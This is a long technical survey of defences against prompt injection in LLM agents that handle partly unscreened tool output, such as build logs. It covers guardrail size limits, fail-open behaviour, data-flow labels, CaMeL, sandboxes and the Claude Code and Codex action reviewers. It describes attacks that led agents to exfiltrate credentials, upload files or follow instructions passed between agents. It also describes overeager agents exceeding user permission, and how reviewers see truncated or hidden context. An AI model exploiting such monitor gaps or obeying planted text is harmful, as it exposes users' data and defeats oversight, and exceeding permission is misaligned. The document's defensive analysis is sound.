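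1. Before a tool call runs, the model states which data it expects, in what format and within what limits. An age, for example, must lie between 0 and 120.
2. The harness runs the call.
3. In a separate query, the model receives the result and this specification, and extracts only the specified values.
4. The agent continues with those values and never sees the rest.

The model writes the specification before it reads the new result, so text in that result cannot influence the specification.

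For the build log, the specification might request the failing step, a file name, a line number and the error message. A few lines of code could confirm that the line number is an integer and that the file exists. This would be more reliable than having the model check them, as Yu and colleagues do. The error message is harder to check because it is free text. It is probably the most useful of the four values, but also the one with enough room for a planted instruction.

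Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need long text in full. For these, Yu and colleagues add *CheckTool*, in which the harness shows the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it doesn't, the harness passes the text to the agent. If it does, the harness either rejects the text or has the model delete the words that prompted the call, then passes on the rest.

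This directly tests whether a text can make the model act, and it needs no list of known attacks. Like action review, it misses text that misleads the agent without prompting a tool call. It can also delete useful material, because harmless build logs often recommend a command that would fix the problem, and a model might well try to run it.

Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo with three openly available models. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the second is the attack success rate under the strongest of three published attacks:

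| Defence | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% / 26.5% | 49.5% / 22.2% | 83.5% / 29.8% |
| ParseData | 54.6% / 4.5% | 38.1% / 1.7% | 63.9% / 2.0% |
| ParseData with the full conversation | 52.6% / 3.6% | 25.8% / 1.4% | 72.2% / 1.2% |
| CheckTool | 53.6% / 2.4% | 33.0% / 2.3% | 42.3% / 2.1% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.5% / 0.5% | 28.9% / 0.0% | 45.4% / 0.1% |

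Yu and colleagues emphasise the combination's very low attack success rates, but it also reduced the number of tasks Qwen3-32B completed by almost half. For that model, ParseData with the full conversation looks much better than the combination, because it completed 27 percentage points more tasks and allowed only about one more successful attack per hundred attempts. Llama 3.1 did worse with the full conversation than without it, which Yu and colleagues attribute to irrelevant history distracting a less capable model. They also found that Qwen3-32B's longer reasoning led CheckTool to mistake ordinary data for triggers and remove it. The completion figures come from 97 tasks, so each task accounts for about one percentage point and small differences mean little.

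Neither module stops an attack that supplies a false value in the right format. In Yu and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address is valid, and the agent calls the tool the user wanted.

### Rewriting the result

Bhagwatkar and colleagues keep more of the text. Their *Sanitizer*, or tool-output firewall, is a language model that receives the user's task, the arguments of the tool call and the result. It rewrites the result without suspected instructions and explains what it removed. A second component, the *Minimizer*, strips unnecessary private data from outgoing tool calls. On AgentDojo, adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer lowered task completion without improving security, because attack success was already zero.

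These are the Sanitizer's results with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Sanitizer | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | – | – |

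Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that such good results from a simple method are a sign of weak benchmarks. In AgentDojo, some attacks overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. Some scoring rules are also too strict. One checks that a colleague has received exactly one new message, so the agent fails if it sends a second message along with the correct one. After the researchers fixed these faults, GPT-4o with no defense completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

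Agent Security Bench has a more serious flaw, because it places the attacker's tools among those the agent has selected and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent chose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. The benchmark also gives an agent full marks just for calling every legitimate tool, in any order. InjecAgent doesn't measure task completion.

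Bhagwatkar and colleagues also consider the attacks weak, because many contain fixed phrases or conspicuous tags. They tested the Sanitizer on the office-chat tasks in three stages, moving to the next stage only when an attack failed. Standard attacks never succeeded. Text disguised as metadata succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and attacks that a language model rewrote up to ten times, using feedback from the defence, added 17.5 points, for a total of 30%. That is far from the Sanitizer's perfect score on the standard benchmark, but much better than PromptArmor's 75.5%. Yu and colleagues used only AgentDojo's published attacks, so their near-zero rates deserve the same caution.

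The Sanitizer's error figures should also be read with caution. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report no false positives, but when they examined nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the Sanitizer, they found that in two of them it had removed information the agent needed. They blame the agent for the other seven.

For the build log, a rewriter would have to copy thousands of tokens of file paths, version numbers and identifiers, and one wrong character could send the agent to the wrong file. On AgentDojo, where most results are short, the Sanitizer already increased output tokens to 2.67 times the undefended figure. A rewriter that cannot decode a string can only drop it or pass it on unchecked.

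### Asking a person

Microsoft (2025) lists user consent workflows among its measures for limiting the damage from indirect prompt injection. In the build case, the harness could show the developer where the encoded string appears and request permission to pass it to the agent. The developer probably can't read the string either, but may recognise it as the signature that the company's own build tool adds to every log, a fact that no screener could get from the text.

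If the system asks the developer about content the screener could not check, an attacker has to fool the developer, which may not be hard. A string that follows the words "build signature" looks legitimate whoever wrote it. People also tire of questions. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and the screener cannot finish 5% of the checks, the developer has to answer ten questions in one task, and the tenth answer may be automatic. An agent working overnight has to stop at the first question and wait for the developer.

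A developer can often judge a proposed action better than they can judge an unreadable string. For example, if an agent tries to change the deployment settings after reading a log that the screener could not fully check, the developer can decide whether to allow the change without decoding the log. Asking about actions leaves the agent free to read in the meantime, so the harness has to ask before the first consequential action.

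### How existing services handle incomplete checks

A harness can choose among these responses only if it learns that the check was incomplete and someone has decided what should happen then. AWS WAF, a firewall that inspects requests to websites, is an older example of making that decision explicit. Depending on the type of site, it inspects the first 8 or 16 kilobytes of a request's body by default, and AWS lets some customers pay to raise the limit to 64. For longer requests, the customer chooses one of three settings. AWS illustrates them with a 9,000-byte body and a rule that looks for a common kind of attack within a limit of 8,192 bytes:

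- *Continue* inspects the first 8,192 bytes and ignores the other 808.
- *Match* treats the request as an attack without looking for one.
- *No match* treats it as free of the attack, also without looking.

"Match" fails closed only if the rule blocks what it matches. If the rule allows matching requests, "Match" lets the oversized request in. The AWS console requires customers to pick a setting, but they can still pick an unsafe one. In *Oversize handling WAF*, a thread on AWS's support forum, a customer says that AWS had asked for a decision by October 2022. The customer wanted to inspect the first 8 kilobytes and ignore the rest, and the accepted answer recommended "Continue". That setting can miss an attack placed later in the request, just as a detector that reads only the beginning of a text can, but the customer at least knew what the firewall would skip.

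Three large cloud services for screening text handle excess length in different ways:

| Service | Documented limits | Response beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters for a prompt, and 10,000 for up to five documents together | An error |
| Google Model Armor | 65,536 tokens of text for prompt injection, and 4 MB for a file | "Match found" if the filter detects an attack, otherwise "execution skipped". It skips larger files |
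| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Rates, such as 50 calls a second | An error for calls above the quota |

The Azure limits come from Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. The build log has roughly 160,000 characters, so a harness would have to split it into at least 16 requests, or four for the excerpt. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists excessive length as one cause of a "bad request" error. An error is hard to confuse with a clean result, but the calling software still needs a rule for what to do with the text. Spotlighting, another of Microsoft's defences, can add to the length. Microsoft's version converts documents to base64, which makes them a third longer, and Microsoft warns that this can push large documents over input limits.

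Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* give the prompt injection filter's limit as 2,000 tokens in May 2025, 10,000 from July 2025 and 65,536 from August 2026. The 10,000-token limit used in the opening build case is therefore out of date. The filter can now take the whole 40,000-token log in one request, if the harness submits the log before trimming it. If the filter detected nothing, it would report "no match found" instead of "execution skipped", though the encoded string might still be unread.

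"Execution skipped" can also hide a detection. Customers can define exclusion rules, which list words and patterns that the filter should not treat as attacks. Google Cloud applies these rules only to the first half megabyte of text. If the text is longer and the filter detects something that the rules don't exclude within that first part, the service reports "execution skipped" because it cannot confirm whether a rule would have excluded the match. A harness that lets skipped text through would then pass on the apparent attack. The accompanying message distinguishes this case from text that is simply too long.

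AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) gives limits per second, not per document. An unofficial source, giulio-leone's proposed change to LiteLLM, *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429*, reports a limit of 25,000 characters per call, with error 429 above it. If this is right, the error is misleading, because AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* lists 429 as the error for exceeding an account's quotas. Software that receives it may treat the service as busy and keep resending a document that will always exceed the limit.

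Bedrock also reports how much of the text its guardrail covered, which the other two would do well to copy. AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* defines two counts, the characters the guardrail covered and the total characters. Dividing the first by the second gives the fraction covered, though this could still include strings that the guardrail processed but could not interpret.

Gateways can hide these limits from the agent's developer by splitting the text. The AISIX gateway sends text to Azure in pieces of up to 10,000 characters, one after another, with no overall time limit, according to its documentation, *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. At half a second per call, the build log would take eight seconds. If a call fails or takes too long, AISIX blocks the request unless the developer has set it to fail open. LiteLLM likewise blocks attachments that it recognises as documents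 but cannot submit for scanning, including oversized files and base64 that fails to decode, though one setting lets them through unscanned.

Model platforms are more likely to fail open. If the filter on Azure's OpenAI models is down or too slow, the request goes ahead without it, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response still carries the normal success code, and only an error message in the filter results shows that no filtering took place. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* says Google's Vertex platform can similarly continue without Model Armor when that service is unavailable. A normal answer therefore doesn't prove that any screening took place. Promptfoo recommends logging skipped and failed checks separately from clean ones.

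## Can an agent use unchecked content safely?

Some designs assume that unread text is hostile and limit what it can cause. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes their shared principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. If a system meets this standard, an instruction planted in the encoded string or in the 32,000 unread tokens of the build log can't make the agent do damage, even if a screener misses it. The paper considers such guarantees unlikely for general-purpose agents that rely on current language models, so each of its designs restricts what the agent can do.

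### Moving a file without reading it

An agent can forward a log without reading it. The harness stores the log under a name such as `$LOG1`, called an opaque reference, and gives the model only that name. When the model requests a call such as "attach `$LOG1` to the ticket", the harness inserts the log's contents as it runs the call. Text planted in the log cannot influence the model because it never enters the model's context.

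*L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for agents that extend their own software, applies the idea to builds. One agent, which has no network access, builds a program, and another runs it. The second agent receives the program by digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's exact bytes, and cannot change it. A digest identifies the file but doesn't show that it is harmless, so the second agent also has no network access and can write only to a fresh directory.

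In the build case, a reference is enough if the developer wants the agent to archive the log or send it to a colleague. The full 40,000-token log reaches its destination, including the encoded string. The harness still has to check that the colleague is allowed to see any passwords in the log. If the recipient is another agent that opens the file, that agent is exposed to the unchecked content instead. A reference also doesn't help with the original task, because the agent can't explain the failure without reading the log.

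### A reader that can only fill in a form

To explain the failure, some model has to read the log. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed giving this work to a second model that has no tools. This isolated reader, which Willison calls the quarantined model, answers questions about untrusted content. A privileged model chooses the actions and sees only trusted text. Ordinary software carries material between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

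1. The privileged model requests the email, and the software stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, and the software gives the text to the isolated reader.
3. The software stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model that it is ready.
4. The privileged model tells the software to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model never receives the email or the summary. Willison assumes that an attacker can at any moment take over the model that reads the email, so the summary is as untrusted as the email. The one exception is an answer chosen from a fixed list of categories, which the software can safely pass to the privileged model after checking that it is on the list.

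Counting the possible answers shows why. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits of information:

| Answer | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight build steps | 8 | 3 bits |
| A line number in the build log | about 4,100 | 12 bits |
| 200 characters of plain text | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,300 bits |

A 200-character string has room for a complete instruction, so Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, restrict the output of the model that reads unchecked content to certain data types. An attacker who controls that model can still make it return the wrong build step or line number, but can't add an instruction.

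The number of bits in an unchecked value is an imperfect measure of its risk. A false line number makes the agent open the wrong part of a log, but a false payment amount with the same number of bits could cause harm. The harness therefore also has to control where the agent uses the value.

For the build log, the reader could process all 40,000 tokens and return the failing step, a line number and one of 16 common causes, which total 19 bits. The privileged model would be exposed only to those 19 bits, even if no screener had read any of the log. The error message is free text, so the harness would keep it in a variable and show it directly to the developer. The harness should disable links and images in the message because, as Willison points out, loading an image can send private data to an attacker's server.

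### Labels that follow the data

Once a system holds both trusted and untrusted values, it needs a way to keep track of them. Information-flow control, an approach from classical computer security, attaches a label to every piece of data and carries it through each operation. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built it into an agent called FIDES at Microsoft. It works in four steps:

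1. **Label data by source.** One part of the label gives the data's integrity, trusted or untrusted. The other gives its confidentiality, as a list of people who may read it.
2. **Combine labels when data mixes.** Trusted and untrusted text together are untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Chloe may read another, only Ben may read a text that draws on both.
3. **Carry the labels through the model.** It is hard to tell which part of a prompt influenced an answer, so the answer receives the combined label of everything in the prompt: ℓ(answer) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ, where ⊔ means "combined with" as in step 2.
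4. **Check the labels before each tool call.** A typical rule allows a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence it. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it.

These rules are ordinary code, so persuasive wording has no effect on them. The harness gives unchecked content the least trusted label. Outsiders could have written any line of the build log, so the harness would label the 7,000 screened tokens untrusted too.

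Under step 3, once an agent has read one untrusted log, everything it does for the rest of the task is untrusted, and the rules block most useful actions. FIDES avoids this by storing in a variable any result that would lower the conversation's trust level. The agent can then ask an isolated reader about the variable. FIDES also records each answer's type in the answer's label, so a rule can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text.

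In the build case, FIDES would store the log in a variable and use the reader to identify which of the eight steps failed. The agent could then post the error message to the project's chat channel without seeing it, if everyone in the channel is allowed to read the log. The recipient comes from the developer's request, and only the message text is untrusted. But the rule on consequential actions would stop the agent from deploying a package version named in the log.

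The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers only direct flows of data. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the secret data that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

They tested three designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion figures below are for tasks without an attack and average the benchmark's four settings. The attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark had misjudged:

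| Design | Tasks completed, rules off | Successful attacks, rules off | Tasks completed, rules on | Successful attacks, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84.3% | 152 | 41.9% | 0 |
| Agent that cannot open variables or query a reader | 46.5% | 0 | 45.9% | 0 |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 21 | 50.0% | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack in all three designs, so FIDES adds usefulness more than security. It completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same rules, and this advantage grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 34 points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, a loss Costa and colleagues call modest. Some of that loss came from the model mixing up variable names or making unnecessary calls. The test did not force the reader's answers into fixed types, so it provides little evidence about that part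 of the design.

### Writing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's steps in advance. As Willison explains, it turns the user's request into a program in a Python-like language and checks what goes into and comes out of each step. The privileged model writes the program before any tool has run. For the build log, a simplified version might be:

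```
log = read_log("latest")
cause = reader("Why did the build fail?", log, choices=CAUSES)
if cause == "missing package":
    open_ticket("Missing package", attachment=log)
else:
    show_user("The cause is not on the list", attachment=log)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can take only paths the program already contains. Text planted in the log can influence which branch the program takes, so it might cause the agent to open an unnecessary ticket, but it can't add a step that emails the source code to a stranger. An attacker could also supply a false value to a permitted step, so CaMeL has a second layer of rules that check where each argument came from and who may read it.

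CaMeL stops fixed attacks very well, but several later tests found that it also leaves many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL lowered attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 41.5% to 0% and task completion from 61.9% to 30.9%. In *Kairos* (2026), it completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. All three papers present competing defences. Hu and colleagues also gave CaMeL three attempts to write a working program instead of the usual ten, but this explains only a small part of the drop in task completion, because they cite a completion rate of about 35% from the original CaMeL paper.

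On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. The researchers also had to describe each tool's output format, because the program has to process results that its author has never seen.

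Newer systems try to track influence more precisely. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), NeuroTaint follows labels through models and ordinary software, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing methods add substantial running time and that developers still lack principled rules for when a system may safely relax a label.

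### Limits on files, networks and credentials

Labels are hard to maintain when an agent writes and runs its own code, since one script can read ten files, combine them and send the result elsewhere. A sandbox avoids this problem by restricting the whole process. The operating system or a virtual machine controls which files the agent can open and which computers it can contact.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better models and screening reduce the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. On one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. Human approval also provided weak protection, because users approved about 93% of the requests they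 saw.

The company therefore recommends setting firm boundaries first. Its coding agent runs in a sandbox where it can read files and write to its workspace, but has no network access by default. Inside those limits it runs largely without interruption. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, which made the agent easier to use.

Limits on what an agent can access or send can stop attacks that screening misses. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving the agent a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, asked it to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Screening tool results would not have caught the instruction because it came from the user, and a reviewer that compares actions with the user's request would have found a match. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials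 out of the agent's reach would have stopped the theft.

Network limits can fail too. Another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's own service. An outside security researcher showed that a planted file could make the agent upload the user's files to that service under an attacker's account. The upload went through because the destination was approved. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permission to use everything the domain offers, and the virtual machine rejects requests that carry someone else's key.

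Narrow credentials limit the damage further. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a weaker token that the user can revoke separately. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent split into two parts. The part that processes untrusted data holds a token for only a minimal set of tools.

For the build case, the harness could place the agent in a sandbox with a copy of the source code and the whole log, but no network access or deployment credentials. The agent could read all 40,000 tokens, decode the string and look for the cause. If planted text took control of it, the agent could damage the copy, write a harmful patch or give a false diagnosis. The sandbox no longer helps once someone accepts the patch, because the code then runs with the build server's permissions. If the build needs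 to download packages, the developer also has to check whether the package site accepts uploads.

### False data in a permitted step

None of these designs can ensure that a build log is true. A false value in the right format, such as the name of the wrong package, still gets through, as it does with Yu and colleagues' ParseData. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the reader produce an empty summary. FIDES can prevent the email from changing what the agent does next, but not from changing what the summary contains. Costa and colleagues' recount of the successful attacks in AgentDojo leaves out those that only altered text in this way.

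Strict rules can stop false data from reaching sensitive actions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests, attacks that plant false data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal rules and 0% of the time with strict ones. Against the other defences, they succeeded between 22.2% and 50.0% of the time. The paper adds that writing a complete set of strict rules is much harder for a real system than for a benchmark.

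A fixed plan can also let unintentional errors go uncorrected. In the maintenance tasks, some agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the main agent's program sometimes used this data without detecting the substitution. An ordinary agent would at least have read the reply before continuing.

### When the next step depends on the text

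Costa and colleagues classified about 20 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo as ones where the agent must see tool results to choose its next action. In one, the agent must pay a bill whose amount and recipient appear only in a file that others could have written. FIDES blocks many of these tasks by design, so even a perfect model could be sure of completing only the other 77, or 79%.

The share is much higher in software work. Hu and colleagues planted instructions in the bug reports of 232 programming tasks. Without a defence, GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed 97.0% of the planted instructions. When an isolated reader could see the bug report but pass nothing on, the acting agent followed none of the instructions but fixed none of the bugs. *Kairos* left CaMeL out of its test on open-ended tasks because CaMeL writes its program before the task begins.

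Twin Agent, the design by Hu and colleagues, lets a little text through. Before each step, the reader looks at what the acting agent has done so far and sends it a hint of at most 100 characters, which a detector checks. With this design, GPT-5.2 fixed 62.5% of the bugs and followed none of the planted instructions, at about twice the cost. An attack designed for Twin Agent succeeded in 4.7% of the tasks. Allowing longer hints improved task completion but also made attacks more successful.

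A 100-character hint can hold about 650 bits, far more than a line number needs. Hu and colleagues rely on the observation that current models rarely follow very short injections, and they offer no formal guarantee. They also treat only the bug report as untrusted in their programming test. Both agents see the full output of every command, so text planted in a build log would reach the acting agent directly.

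*Kairos* instead lets the agent choose its steps but holds back some of their effects. Without an attack, it completed 51.7% of open-ended tasks, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. Only 1.7% of attacks on these tasks succeeded, but completion during attacks was 37.1% instead of 55.5%, because later steps often needed an effect that the system was still holding.

### Content with the wrong label

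All label-based protection depends on someone labelling the sources correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. This gives a clear baseline, but their labels therefore covered every route the attacks took. The developer of a real system has no list of those routes. For example, a developer who labelled the build log as trusted because a company server produced it would also be marking the strangers' text inside it as trusted.

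Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The main agent placed the summary in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated all of those instructions as its user's words, wrote a plan that included the extra email, and sent it. The researchers prove that any hierarchy of such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results to one another.

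Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. Across five models, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of cases without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Its completion rate on the maintenance tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's. It also inherits a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

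Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document from untrusted to trusted after a prompt injection detector has passed it, though they warn against weakening the guarantees in this way. The agent's safety would then depend on coverage again. If the detector read only the first 512 tokens of the build log, the other 39,488 would become trusted without being checked.

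## How do Claude Code and Codex deal with incomplete views?

Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, auto-review, use a model rather than labels to decide whether a risky action may go ahead. That model sees only part of what the agent has read. Anthropic deliberately hides all tool results from its reviewer. OpenAI shows them to its reviewer but shortens them, often drastically.

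Both reviewers replace a person who may not have been paying much attention, since Claude Code users approved nearly every request they saw. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had given Codex standing permission to run any command beginning with "python".

### A reviewer that reads no tool results

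Suppose the agent in the build case runs in auto mode. It reads the log, changes a setting in the project and reruns the build. Only the last step normally goes to the action reviewer. File reads skip review because they change nothing, although the probe still scans the returned text. Edits inside the project directory also skip review because the developer can inspect them later through version control. The reviewer handles most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

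For the build command, the reviewer receives the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the tool results and everything the agent has written in its own words.

Anthropic removes tool results from the reviewer's input because they are the main route for hostile text, which the reviewer might otherwise obey. It removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user agreed to something earlier. The reviewer has to judge the action by its likely effects and by what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised.

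Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and tool results to what the reviewer saw. The reviewer then did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent that is trying to help goes beyond what the user allowed. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. It doesn't report the size of the drop, and it appears to have added both kinds of text at once, so the result doesn't show that tool results alone make the reviewer worse. A reviewer that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

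When tool results are hidden from the reviewer, it can't tell where a value came from. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this, because the job might belong to someone else. But it would have no more information if the search result had named the user as the owner, because that result would be hidden too.

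The same problem can affect the build case. If the log reports a missing package, the obvious repair is to install it. The reviewer's default rules make an exception for packages the project already lists as dependencies. If this package isn't listed, installing it looks like the agent's own idea, because the reviewer doesn't see the log line that justifies it. The reviewer may then block a correct repair. It would see much the same command if an attacker had planted the line, so it can't block the attack without also blocking the repair.

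The reviewer can see some otherwise hidden content in the tool calls. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, an earlier call contains the script's text, and the reviewer is supposed to judge what the script does. The text of a downloaded script appears only in a tool result or on the disk. For such cases, the reviewer has a rule against running code from outside repositories, which depends on the code's source rather than its contents.

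Delegation creates another gap. When the main agent gives part of a task to a second agent, its instructions replace the user's messages in reviews of the second agent's actions, so everything in those instructions looks authorised. A planted instruction got through Peters-Gill and colleagues' three-agent system in the same way. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the assignment before the handover, while the user's words are still available for comparison. The reviewer also checks the second agent's actions when that agent reports back, but a problem found then leads only to a warning.

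### What the probe may leave unread

Only the probe checks tool results for planted text. When it flags a result, it warns the agent to distrust the content and return to the user's request, but it leaves the text in place. A false alarm therefore disrupts little work, but after a true alarm the agent still has to read the hostile instruction and decide what to do.

Anthropic doesn't say how much of a long result the probe reads, whether it decodes anything, or what happens if it can't finish. It does say the probe runs on its servers. Claude Code runs commands on the developer's machine and presumably trims their output there, so the probe probably receives the trimmed version. For a failed build, that would be an excerpt from the beginning and end of the output.

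The word "probe" suggests that it may be one of the activation classifiers that Anthropic reportedly runs on tool outputs. If so, it would have no separate context window to overflow, but it could still miss a short attack in a long result, as some probes tested on Gemini did.

With so little known about the probe, much depends on the rest of the system. For planted text to cause a harmful action that needs review, three things must happen:

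P(harmful action) = P(probe misses the text) × P(agent obeys it) × P(reviewer allows the action)

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. If the text is in a part the probe skipped, the first factor is 1, and protection depends on the agent and the reviewer. Edits inside the project skip review, so for them the last factor is also 1. Anthropic's published measurements are relevant only to the last factor.

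### How often Claude Code's reviewer is wrong

The action reviewer, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the model looks at the same input again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic reported these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
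|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had stopped, which cut mistaken blocks from 850 to 40. It also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

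These figures measure only action review, not the probe's error rate. The third row is closest to the case where planted text has already taken over the agent. If the agent then tried to send data out, about one in 18 attempts would get through, assuming they resembled the synthetic ones. An attacker who studied the reviewer would probably succeed more often.

The 17% amounts to nine misses out of 52. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set of overeager actions, so the 6.6% is probably optimistic. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, which suggests it averages several runs.

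In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but read too much into something the user said. Hidden tool results had little to do with these misses. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to overwrite the recorded history of those changes. The reviewer treated the request as permission. Anthropic tried different instructions to correct this, but none was worth its side effects.

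Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all permission checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process.

### How Codex shortens the history

Codex relies first on a sandbox, where the agent works without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that go to a reviewer, such as commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections and edits outside the permitted directories. In an illustrative breakdown by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which denies seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three.

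The reviewer is a second Codex agent with a narrower job. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls, tool results and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. A long session would soon overwhelm it, so the harness gives it a shortened history. *Add guardian approval MVP* (2026), the change that added the reviewer to Codex's open-source code in March, shows how the original version did this:

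1. The harness shortens each tool call or result to at most 1,000 tokens and each message to 2,000. It keeps the beginning and the end, with a marker between them that gives the approximate number of omitted tokens.
2. It keeps every user message, because these show what the user authorised.
3. It works backwards from the newest of the other entries and keeps up to 40 of them. Messages, including the user's, have a total budget of 10,000 tokens, and tool entries have a separate 10,000. If an entry doesn't fit, the harness skips it and tries the next older one.
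4. If it has dropped any entries, it adds a note saying that earlier ones are missing.
5. It adds the proposed action, and shortens any text field in it that exceeds 1,000 tokens.

Separate budgets prevent a few long tool results from crowding out the conversation, but the reviewer still gets very little of each one. If the agent in the build case had received the 8,000-token excerpt, the reviewer would see roughly the first 500 and last 500 tokens, or 12.5% of the excerpt and 2.5% of the log. Nine results of this length would almost fill the tool budget. Even if all the results were short, 40 entries could hold at most 20 calls with their results, or a tenth of a 200-call session.

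The last step can also hide part of the action under review. According to a summary of the change, reviews of code edits include the full edit, but one test supplies a 10,000-line edit and checks that the reviewer's version is shorter. The reviewer would be approving lines it had not seen. Missing lines from the edit are more serious than a gap in the history, because they are part of what Codex is about to do.

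### What the reviewer does about missing text

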